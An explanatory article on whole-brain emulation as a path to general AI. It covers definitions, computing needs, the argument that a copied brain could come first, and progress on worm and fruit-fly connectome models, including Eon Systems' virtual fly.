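# Whole-brain emulation as a route to general AI: computing needs, running speed and copying

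## What a whole-brain emulation is

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. People informally call the idea "mind uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain. A working emulation of one could presumably do any mental work the original could, and would therefore count as general AI, a machine able to do about the full range of human intellectual work.

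Most of the vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford where neuroscientists met specialists in brain scanning and computing. The roadmap defined the goal and listed the conditions for reaching it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveyed what laboratories had achieved since then and kept the central definitions.

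### Neurons, synapses and wiring

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A typical neuron collects input on branching fibres called dendrites. When the combined input pushes the voltage across its outer membrane past a threshold, the cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels down another fibre, the axon, towards other cells. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a stronger stimulus produces more frequent spikes, not bigger ones. Recorded neurons in the human cortex often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at baseline, and some reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

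An axon meets the next cell at a synapse, where an arriving spike usually releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Some changes fade within seconds, while others last for hours or days, and neuroscientists think the lasting ones underlie learning and memory. Plasticity refers to the changes in synapses and wiring by which a brain learns. A brain model without long-term plasticity might react sensibly for a while, but it could not form new memories.

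A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, through which synapses. It leaves out much else that shapes what a brain does, including hormones and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, often slowly). Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also influence what a brain does to some extent.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that takes up only a tenth of its volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. The number of synapses is much less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The most precise estimate they cite, 164 trillion give or take 17 percent, covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. Working figures for the whole brain include 100 trillion and 170 trillion, both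 near the bottom of the range. The choice of figure affects estimates of computing needs, since updating the synapses often takes more computation than updating the neurons.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a new computer run programs written for an old one by reproducing, step by step, how the old machine's processor changed the contents of its memory. It does not reproduce the voltages inside the old machine's components, because the programs don't depend on them. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to brains. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal chain of causes that produces them, at a chosen level of description.

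They also define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a system has an internal state x that changes by a fixed rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if its rule is also the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

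Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny differences in the starting state grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains work despite being noisy, so they suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated person would then need to say only the kind of thing the original might have said, not the same words at the same moment. This looser standard seems reasonable, but it makes success harder to check, since a tester would need to know how much the original's behaviour varies.

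Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or find that it was missing. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

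A model can be an emulation without being a good one. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against recordings from the biological brain. They count a model as "whole brain", a term that other writers use loosely, if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the brain it represents.

Success could also mean several things. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, a modest emulation would produce activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A better one would show the full range of human behaviour and learning, and a still better one would resemble one individual's brain more than anyone else's. Above these they place filling a human social role, such as a job; having conscious experience; and being the same person as the original. For general AI, the relevant test is whether an emulation could do a job, and passing it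 does not appear to require any strong assumption about consciousness. Here, "emulated mind" means the person-like mind that a running human emulation would have if it worked.

### Brain-inspired AI and models fitted to recordings

Brain-inspired AI, often called neuromorphic AI, borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. An early example is SNARC, which Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built in 1951 from vacuum tubes and motorised dials. Its small network of neuron-like units learned by reinforcement. The artificial neural networks in today's language models belong to the same broad family. Their units are very loosely modelled on neurons, but engineers choose the layout and training on data determines the connection strengths, so no unit corresponds to a particular biological neuron. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares brain-inspired AI to an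 aeroplane, which flies with jet engines and a metal frame, without reproducing a bird's feathers or muscles.

Statistical models fitted to brain recordings are harder to classify because they describe real brains. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss one that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, a neural network trained on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. It learned to predict how individual neurons would respond to new films, and its artificial neurons responded most strongly to the same orientations and positions in the visual field as the real ones. But the researchers gave it no wiring diagram, and training shaped its internal parts only to make its predictions accurate. It is therefore a simulation by the definitions above, though one based on much better information than the diary model.

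This distinction is less sharp in practice. Building an emulation would also require recordings of neural activity to set quantities that the anatomy does not reveal, and quite different settings can produce similar activity. A model may therefore have the right wiring and the right output but produce that output differently from the brain. This is partly why it makes sense to grade models on several separate scales, as Zanichelli and colleagues do. Their scales include the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types and the kinds of plasticity.

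### Scanning, translating and running

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three steps: scan the brain, translate the scan into a model, and run the model.

The scan has to cover the entire brain at a resolution fine enough to follow every connection. The thinnest axons, and the necks of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit, can be 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across or less, so the images need to resolve details of about 5 nanometres. The usual method destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.

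The scan must also capture whatever determines how each part functions, and shape may not be enough for this. Electron microscopes show the outlines of cells very well but reveal little about which neurotransmitter a synapse uses or which ion channels (the pores that let electric current through the membrane) a neuron has. Encouragingly, Holler and colleagues combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy of the same mouse tissue in 2021 and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. But when Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one by one in the roundworm *C. elegans*, the signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because some travelled outside the synapses.

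Translation turns the images into a working description of the brain. Software has to line up the slices, correct distortions, fill in missing data and trace each fibre from slice to slice. It then has to find the synapses, identify each cell's type and estimate numerical properties such as synaptic strength. The result should be a database of all the brain's parts and connections, with equations for how each part changes over time. Raw images of one human brain at 10 nanometres would fill roughly 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with a worldwide digital storage capacity of about 16 zettabytes in 2025.

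Running the model requires a computer that can store the state of all these parts and keep updating it. It also requires a simulated or robotic body and an environment for that body to act in, because a brain cut off from its senses and muscles soon stops working normally. Researchers disagree about how closely the body must match the original. Some think that learned movements and even temperament depend on the original body and its chemistry. Others point out that people lose limbs and receive cochlear implants without becoming someone else, and conclude that an adequate generic body would do.

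Zanichelli and colleagues divide the steps slightly differently. They treat recording the activity of living brains as a separate step, because the recordings help both to set the model's parameters and to check whether it behaves correctly. They expect that recording every neuron in a human brain at once will remain impossible, perhaps forever. Modelers would then have to infer most of the missing parameters from structure alone, using rules learned in smaller animals.

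### How much detail is enough

Each of these steps depends on how finely the model describes the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels from John Fiala, a participant in the workshop, in which higher numbers mean finer detail.

| Level | Name | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
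| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within neurons |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
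| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where these assemblies lie inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A typical level 4 model uses simple "integrate-and-fire" neurons, which accumulate charge, leak some of it, and fire and reset when the charge reaches a threshold. At level 5, modellers usually divide each neuron into compartments and calculate the currents through its ion channels, often with equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived from experiments on the squid's giant axon.

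Coarse models of the brain take relatively little computing power to run, but building one requires knowing what whole brain areas compute, which nobody fully understands. Fine models rest on better-understood physics and chemistry, but they need far more data and computing power.

An emulation can leave out the finer levels only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that above some level, finer detail no longer changes the behaviour that matters. For example, physicists can predict how a laser beam builds up and dies away without following every atom, and a digital computer's logic can be described without the details of its electric currents. Turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones, so no level of detail is safe to drop.

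Nobody knows which of these the brain resembles, or where a cut-off would lie if it has one. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it could plausibly lie at the synapse, with a simple rule for a synapse's effects replacing its detailed chemistry. Another candidate is the step from individual molecules to their concentrations. There is some reason for caution, because stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances do sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom held that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible without a usable cut-off.

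In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants settled on levels 4 to 6. Two hoped that coarser models would do, and two thought that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. The poll recorded the opinions of a small group already interested in the subject, and later work has not measured which level is needed. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question, and the computing estimates in the 2008 roadmap differ by a factor of about 10^15 depending on the level. Finding out requires emulating small pieces of nervous tissue at different levels and comparing each model with the original.

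### Four computing terms

FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. Memory capacity is the amount of data the hardware can hold ready for use. Memory bandwidth is the amount of that data it can read or write per second. The speed factor is the number of seconds of brain time a model simulates per second of clock time, so 1 is real time and anything below 1 is slower.

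The largest human-scale model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is a simplified simulation of 86 billion neurons. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, between 65 and 118.8 times slower than real time.

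## The argument that the first general AI would be a copied brain

The argument has four premises:

1. The brain produces general intelligence through physical processes that a computer can reproduce.
2. People who understand the brain's parts can copy the whole without understanding how the whole thinks.
3. Scanning, modelling and computer hardware can all reach the level that a human emulation requires.
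4. They will reach it before anyone builds general AI in another way.

If all four premises are true, the first general AI will be an emulation. The first three show only that an emulation is possible, so someone could accept them and still expect another kind of AI to arrive decades sooner. Premise 2 is also the main reason for believing premise 4. Designing a mind from scratch seems to require a theory of how minds work. If copying one does not, an emulation could be running before anyone has that theory.

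### Who thought emulation would come first

Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research and later became an economist, set out the whole argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks people ever face. Computers would then match the brain's raw power well before programmers knew how to make them think. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn to model synapses, cells or small clusters of cells well enough to predict how each one changes as its neighbours act on it. A team could then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run all the models together, producing human-level software that nobody had designed.

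Hanson called this scenario "rather likely". He admitted that his view of AI's difficulty was an impression that many AI researchers did not share, and he suggested how readers might prepare their savings in case AI came first. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated workers, he again put emulations before other kinds of AI. He assumed that emulations would arrive within about a century, while other approaches to AI would take two to four centuries at the pace researchers had described to him.

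Other well-known writers on the subject expected intelligent machines to arrive without uploading. *Pattern Identity*, a later discussion of uploading, retells a scene from Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) in which a robot surgeon uses microscopic instruments to scan the top few millimetres of a patient's exposed brain. The surgeon models that layer on a computer, checks the model against the living tissue, lets the model take over from the tissue and moves deeper. Moravec, a roboticist, offered this as a way for people to keep up with the intelligent machines he expected robotics to produce anyway. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that uploading would follow by the end of the 2030s. He valued brain scanning largely because engineers could use the findings to build AI.

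Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that emulation had a well-defined goal and looked reachable by extending existing technology, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. They listed assumptions that correspond to premises 1 to 3, including that brain activity is computable, that knowing the parts and their interactions is enough to emulate a brain, and that a practical computer could run the model. They did not assume premise 4. They said that AI might overtake emulation and would then remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for it.

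In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described emulation as one of several routes to machines far more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to part of the book, gives his rough date for the necessary technologies as mid-century. But Bostrom thought that AI would probably come first even if work on emulation went quickly, because AI designers would learn what they needed from partial emulations. Of these writers, only Hanson argued that a copied brain was likely to come first.

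### Whether a brain is computable

According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything that a physical system can compute. Sandberg and Bostrom argue from this that if a brain's activity amounts to computing some function, a program can compute the same function. They add that even if the thesis is true, such a program might not finish in any practical time.

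The physicist Roger Penrose made the best-known objection in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He argued that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of formal rules can prove, so their thinking cannot be explained as a running program. He looked to a future theory of quantum gravity to explain what else is involved. The usual reply is that mathematicians make mistakes, and that Penrose's argument works only if they can know that their own reasoning is free of contradictions. Hanson thought it extremely unlikely that quantum gravity mattered in the brain. He argued that ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and that brain states survive small disturbances, so a good enough model of each small unit should exist, even if it is hard to find.

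Ordinary quantum effects would pose a different problem. Computers can solve the equations of quantum mechanics, but the work grows enormously with the number of particles. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that simulating every particle in a brain would plausibly be enough even if quantum theories of the mind are correct. Such a simulation might never be practical, and quantum physics may also prevent anyone from scanning a brain precisely enough to set one up. These difficulties would count against premise 3 but not premise 1.

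Another worry is that voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, while a digital computer has to round them off. This seems less serious, since rounding errors matter only if they exceed the brain's own noise.

Nobody has identified a brain process that a computer could not, in principle, reproduce, so this premise looks like the safest of the four. It could still hold if someone found one, as long as the process made no difference to behaviour, and Sandberg and Bostrom word their own assumption to allow for this.

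### Ability and consciousness

Many people who doubt that a computer could be a mind doubt that it could be conscious. They think an emulation might do everything the original could do and feel nothing. Hanson answered that the copy would at least have to act as if it felt, since the original acts that way. Acting that way would be enough for the argument about general AI, unless ability requires feeling.

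The philosopher Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, considers whether an emulated brain would be conscious. He grants for the sake of argument that everything neurons do is computable, then compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious. On the higher-order theory, a state is conscious when the mind has another thought about it. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so a copy with the right organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of. The biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, ties consciousness to the particular biology of living neurons. If Block is right, an emulation on a silicon chip would not be conscious.

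Part of Block's evidence comes from a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, who briefly showed people three rows of four letters. When a cue picked out one row just after the letters vanished, people could name three or four of its letters, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four letters in total. Block concludes that people consciously see more than they can report, which is a problem for any theory that equates consciousness with availability for report. Other philosophers dispute this reading, and Mandelbaum argues only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility.

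Mandelbaum then asks what an unconscious emulation could do. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation that felt nothing might want nothing, and without wants it would have no reason to work on any problem. It might not even have beliefs, if part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to produce action. He concludes that such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody understood or knew how to control.

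The problem with this argument is that an emulation, by definition, reproduces whatever caused the original to act. Suppose a scientist works late because she longs for recognition. If the longing affects what her neurons do, an accurate model has to include those effects, and the copy will work late too. If it does not, leaving the longing out will not change the copy's behaviour. A copy that sat idle would therefore be missing some physical cause of action, so it would not be a faithful emulation. Mandelbaum's worry is a stronger objection to the idea that a wiring diagram alone contains all those causes.

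### Copying without understanding

Premise 2 is appealing because a theory of the mind has seemed far off to experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll, taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, on when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of 89 voters, 26 chose "within the next 100 years or more" and 19 chose "never", together about half of the votes.

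Hanson compared copying a brain to porting software, that is, moving a program to a new type of machine or rewriting it in a new language. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly argue that an emulation mainly requires knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals, rather than why it is organised that way. For example, some neuroscientists think that rhythmic firing across groups of neurons binds separate features into a single concept. If the rhythms arise from the properties of individual neurons and their connections, a correct model of those will produce the rhythms even if the modellers don't know the theory.

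Emulators for old computers show that this can work. Someone who writes one for a 1980s games console does not have to know how any of the games work. If she reproduces the processor's instructions correctly, the emulator will run games she has never seen.

If a team's first human emulation fell silent or had something like an epileptic seizure, the fault could be a mistraced axon, a missing hormone or a slightly wrong rule for how synapses strengthen. An engineer who knew what each circuit was for could look for the one that was malfunctioning. A team with only a list of parts would have nowhere obvious to start. Hanson himself thought that models that got details such as the hormonal control of emotion wrong would probably go mad.

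Defenders of premise 2 can reply that people debug computer emulators without understanding the programs. They run the same instruction on the old processor and the emulated one, and any mismatch in the results points to the faulty part. Modellers could do something similar with nervous tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom call for test cases in which the biology is already known, so that researchers can check scans and models against them before moving to larger systems. They suggest the retina as an early target because it is accessible, well studied and not excessively complex. They also suggest training an animal before scanning it, then testing whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. That test would show whether a memory had survived scanning and emulation, even if nobody knew how the animal's brain had stored it.

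But the comparison with computers has limits, because neuroscientists have nothing like a processor's manual, which lists a finite number of instructions and the exact result of each. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, with researchers still finding more. They thought a model would probably have to include all the ways these chemicals modify neural activity. A modelled neuron also only approximates a real one. Even if every modelled neuron passed its own test, small errors shared by billions of them could push the whole brain into a state that no healthy brain enters. To correct that, the team would need to know something about how the larger system keeps itself stable.

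Sandberg and Bostrom accept much of this. They write that emulation requires some functional understanding, to decide which data matter and to recognise whether the result is behaving properly. Premise 2 then claims only that copying a brain requires much less understanding than designing a mind. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much less. Mandelbaum notes that researchers published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986 but still understand its roughly 300 neurons poorly.

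Mandelbaum also objects that wiring is the wrong thing to copy. Neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, and can turn a whole circuit on or off. In the roundworm, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can cause sleep, calm or hallucinations within minutes, probably without changing any connections. He argues that if the properties that matter lie below the level of the neuron, copying a brain would require knowing far more about it and recording far more of it, and emulation would lose its advantage over other routes to AI.

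This is a good argument against the view that a connectome is enough to emulate a brain. It is weaker against the 2008 proposal, which called for models that include the state of each synapse and probably its chemistry. Including chemistry makes premise 3 harder to satisfy and requires more low-level knowledge, but modellers still don't need to explain how the brain thinks.

### The spillover objection

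Even if all this went well, the work might produce a different kind of AI along the way. Some cell types are common and easy to record from, while others are rare or lie deep in the brain, so researchers will learn about the brain piece by piece. For a long time, they will know enough to model some parts of it but not others.

An incomplete model of the brain might be very useful to an AI designer, even if it couldn't be used to copy a person. A designer who learned how the cortex adjusts its synapses could build that rule into an artificial network and ignore hormones, the brainstem and personal memories. Where the biology was still unknown, she could use any method that worked, including ordinary machine learning, while an emulation team would have to find the method the brain actually uses. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge this possibility, and give the example of cortical circuits and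 learning rules that run efficiently enough to serve as a general learning system. This is also why Bostrom later expected AI to come before emulation.

One reply is that brain data may give little insight into how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom think it entirely possible to know all the brain's components and interactions without understanding how they produce intelligence. If so, AI designers could have all this data and still not know which features to use in their own systems. This seems most likely with wiring maps, which show where signals can go but not the rules by which connections change.

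Parts of a brain may also be useless on their own. In the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a commenter compares emulation to stealing an advanced technology from a locked room, where a thief who gets better at picking locks gains nothing until the door opens and then gets everything. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion thread, raises the question of whether pieces of emulated tissue would work separately. Its opening contributor notes that people who lose a little brain tissue to a stroke keep most of their abilities, but this doesn't show that the lost piece could do anything without the rest of the brain.

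The order in which the technologies mature also matters. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that if computing power matures last, researchers will first run a series of increasingly complex animal emulations, which AI designers would have years to study. If the last obstacle is scanning resolution, image interpretation or neuron modelling, powerful computers will already be available when it is overcome. Researchers might then move quickly from simple animals to people, leaving little time for anyone to use the partial results to build a rival AI.

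These replies show that spillover is not inevitable, but they are least convincing about learning. An emulation has to keep learning to do a job, so its builders must program the brain's learning rules into the model. Anyone with access to that program could then try the rules in other networks. The rules might work only with the brain's own wiring, but if they work more widely, brain-inspired AI could arrive before the rest of the emulation is finished.

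*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* extends the objection, arguing that emulations would soon become obsolete even if they came first. Engineers could change an emulation far more easily than a living brain, and could run huge numbers of cheap experiments to test each change. Employers would want the improved versions, which would soon stop resembling the people they came from. Hanson had expected the opposite, reasoning that people who understood the brain too poorly to design a mind could not redesign one either. This dispute concerns how long emulations would last, and an emulation that became obsolete within a year could still have been the first general AI.

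### What AI researchers thought

Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers about emulation in a survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies. Respondents could choose any number of research approaches from a list of those that "might contribute the most" to machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

Overall, 29 percent of survey respondents chose whole-brain emulation. The figure was 46 percent among people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, and zero among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. This was the only significant difference between the groups on this question.

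Both figures come from small groups. The 46 percent is about 33 of 72 people at conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. The attendees were already committed to general AI as a goal, and some would have known Bostrom's work on emulation. The zero comes from the 29 of the 100 most-cited authors who replied. If five of the hundred had favoured emulation, a random sample of 29 would have missed all five about one time in six. Emulation was clearly a minority view among leading AI researchers, but the survey cannot show that none of them held it.

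The question also did not ask which approach would succeed first. Someone who expected AI designers to succeed first, with help from emulation research, could reasonably have chosen emulation. More respondents chose "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience" (42 percent) than emulation, and that option is close to the borrowing that the spillover objection predicts. The respondents' foresight was mixed. Their most popular choice was cognitive science, at 48 percent, while artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the main ingredients of today's language models, came fourth, fifth and sixth.

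## How far animal brains have been scanned and run

Researchers can test premise 2, that copying a brain does not require understanding how it thinks, on animals whose brains are small enough to map. So far, every team has had to add something its map did not contain, such as fitted synapse strengths or a separately trained program for moving the legs. These additions would be unnecessary if wiring were all that mattered, because a complete connectome and one standard description of a neuron would then be enough to reproduce the animal's behaviour. How strongly a model supports premise 2 depends on how much of its behaviour comes from the additions.

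### The roundworm

Mapping the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons, took 15 years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the mappers' computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the task, so they traced the neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from nerve to muscle and 600 gap junctions, which join cells electrically. Their 1986 map combined material from five worms, so a model based on it does not represent any individual worm. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals, and up to 40 or 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

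OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, added a body, muscles and models of ion channels to the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project inferred the missing values from related channels in other species. The simulated neurons drive the body but receive no signals back from it. The model can crawl but cannot yet follow a scent or learn.

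In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, the model's sensory input changes as its body moves. The model includes 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel. Its body has 96 muscles and moves in realistic zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it.

BAAIWorm's modellers took its connections from the worm's wiring diagram, which doesn't give signal strengths. They checked five neurons against electrical recordings and set the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They used an optimisation to adjust the strengths of the connections until activity across the network resembled recordings from living worms. When they removed the synapses or gap junctions, this activity broke down and the simulated worm moved forward less well, so the model does depend on its connections. The synapse strengths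 may still be wrong, and they stay fixed once the optimisation ends, so BAAIWorm can't learn to approach a smell associated with food, as a real worm can.

The worm's wiring has been public for forty years, and nobody has built a model that does everything a worm does. This is good evidence that a connectome alone is not enough. It is weaker evidence against emulation, because for most of that time researchers also lacked the other measurements an emulation needs. They could not switch on chosen worm neurons with light until 2005, and tracking single neurons as the worm bent remained difficult for longer. The worm may also be unusually hard to emulate for its size. Few of its neurons are thought to fire spikes, and it relies heavily on chemical signals that travel outside the synapses.

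### The fruit fly's wiring as a working model

The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука on whether a brain can run from its wiring map, reports that hundreds of researchers and volunteers corrected the tracing software where it had merged two neurons or cut one short. It adds that another program predicted each synapse's neurotransmitter from its appearance.

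FlyWire covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. Newer maps include both. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system by the Janelia research campus, Google and partners. In June 2026, *Nature* published another, which traces how the nervous system connects with the rest of the body. Earlier maps left out those connections, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

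The best test of what wiring can do comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They turned the FlyWire map into a model of 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons. The voltage v of each neuron follows

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀))/T,

where v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, g is the input still arriving from other neurons, and T is a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to v₀. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike then changes g in every neuron downstream, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between the two cells. The change is positive or negative depending on the predicted neurotransmitter.

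The map supplied only the connections and the number of synapses in each. Nobody has measured the threshold and time constant of every neuron, so the researchers used the same values for all of them, taken from earlier research. They were free to choose only one number, the effect of a single synapse. They did not train the model on behaviour.

The researchers first switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. Activity spread through the network to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Real flies extend the proboscis when they taste sugar. With the correct wiring, MN9 became active in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it became active in one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's own wiring, not just on having a large network with plausible neurons.

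### What 95 percent accuracy means

To find which other neurons could trigger the movement, the researchers then activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one at a time, and predicted whether MN9 would fire. They tested the predictions by shining light on flies with light-sensitive proteins in the same neurons and watching whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted in real flies | Proboscis did not lift |
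|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 types | 91 types |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But most types do nothing to the proboscis, so a rule that always predicted "no lifting" would have been right 87 percent of the time. That rule would have missed all 14 types that do trigger the movement, whereas the model identified 10 of them, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, including those about taste and grooming, 91 percent were correct, or 84 percent excluding the proboscis screen.

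These are yes-or-no answers about single effects, such as whether a neuron responds to water. They do not measure how closely the model reproduces the brain's activity from moment to moment. Shiu and colleagues thought the model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

Even so, the model predicted a previously unknown effect of Ir94e neurons, a little-studied class of taste neurons. Earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model they suppressed feeding. When researchers activated them in live flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar but still extended it towards strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

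The model's mistakes also helped show what it leaves out. No neuron in the model fires unless something excites it, so an inhibitory neuron has no background activity to suppress. In a real fly, one inhibitory neuron can quiet a second and so allow a third to fire. The researchers suspect that the model failed to identify one feeding neuron because it can't reproduce this effect. Another neuron it missed, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules that the model doesn't include. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides had the same effect on feeding as silencing the whole cell.

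So wiring predicted a good deal about two circuits that run from sensation to movement in a few steps. This supports premise 2, because nobody had to program a theory of feeding. It does not show how well the same method would work for behaviour that depends on hunger, mood or memory.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", as Futurism reported. He also wrote that viewers were seeing a copy of a biological brain making a body move. The company later posted that it had uploaded a fruit fly.

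In his announcement, which appears in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, he said that the underlying brain model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That figure matches the result of the proboscis screen, which tested only whether a single movement happened. The figure does not measure how accurately the virtual fly walks or anything else its body does.

Eon gave a more careful account in a technical post three days after the video, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined several existing models:

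| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | The 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues, built from the connectome |
| Vision | A published model of the fly's motion-detecting pathway, with little effect on behaviour so far |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a physical model with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Leg movements | Control programs trained to imitate real flies |
| Links from brain to body | A few output neurons, with the size of their effects chosen by hand |

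The simulation runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches food, the program activates taste neurons in the brain model and calculates how the activity spreads. It then reads a few of the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body and number more than 1,000 in a real fly. Two types steer the fly, another sets its forward speed and another starts grooming, while the motor neuron MN9 starts feeding. The control programs turn these commands into joint movements, and the body's new position determines the next sensory input. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

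The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns, grooms or eats, while the trained programs control how its legs move. The lifelike walk, probably the most striking thing in the video, comes from those programs and so is not evidence about the connectome. Feeding and grooming do provide such evidence, but the 2024 model had already produced the signals for both without a body. The virtual fly also has no hormones or hunger and cannot learn. Eon says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

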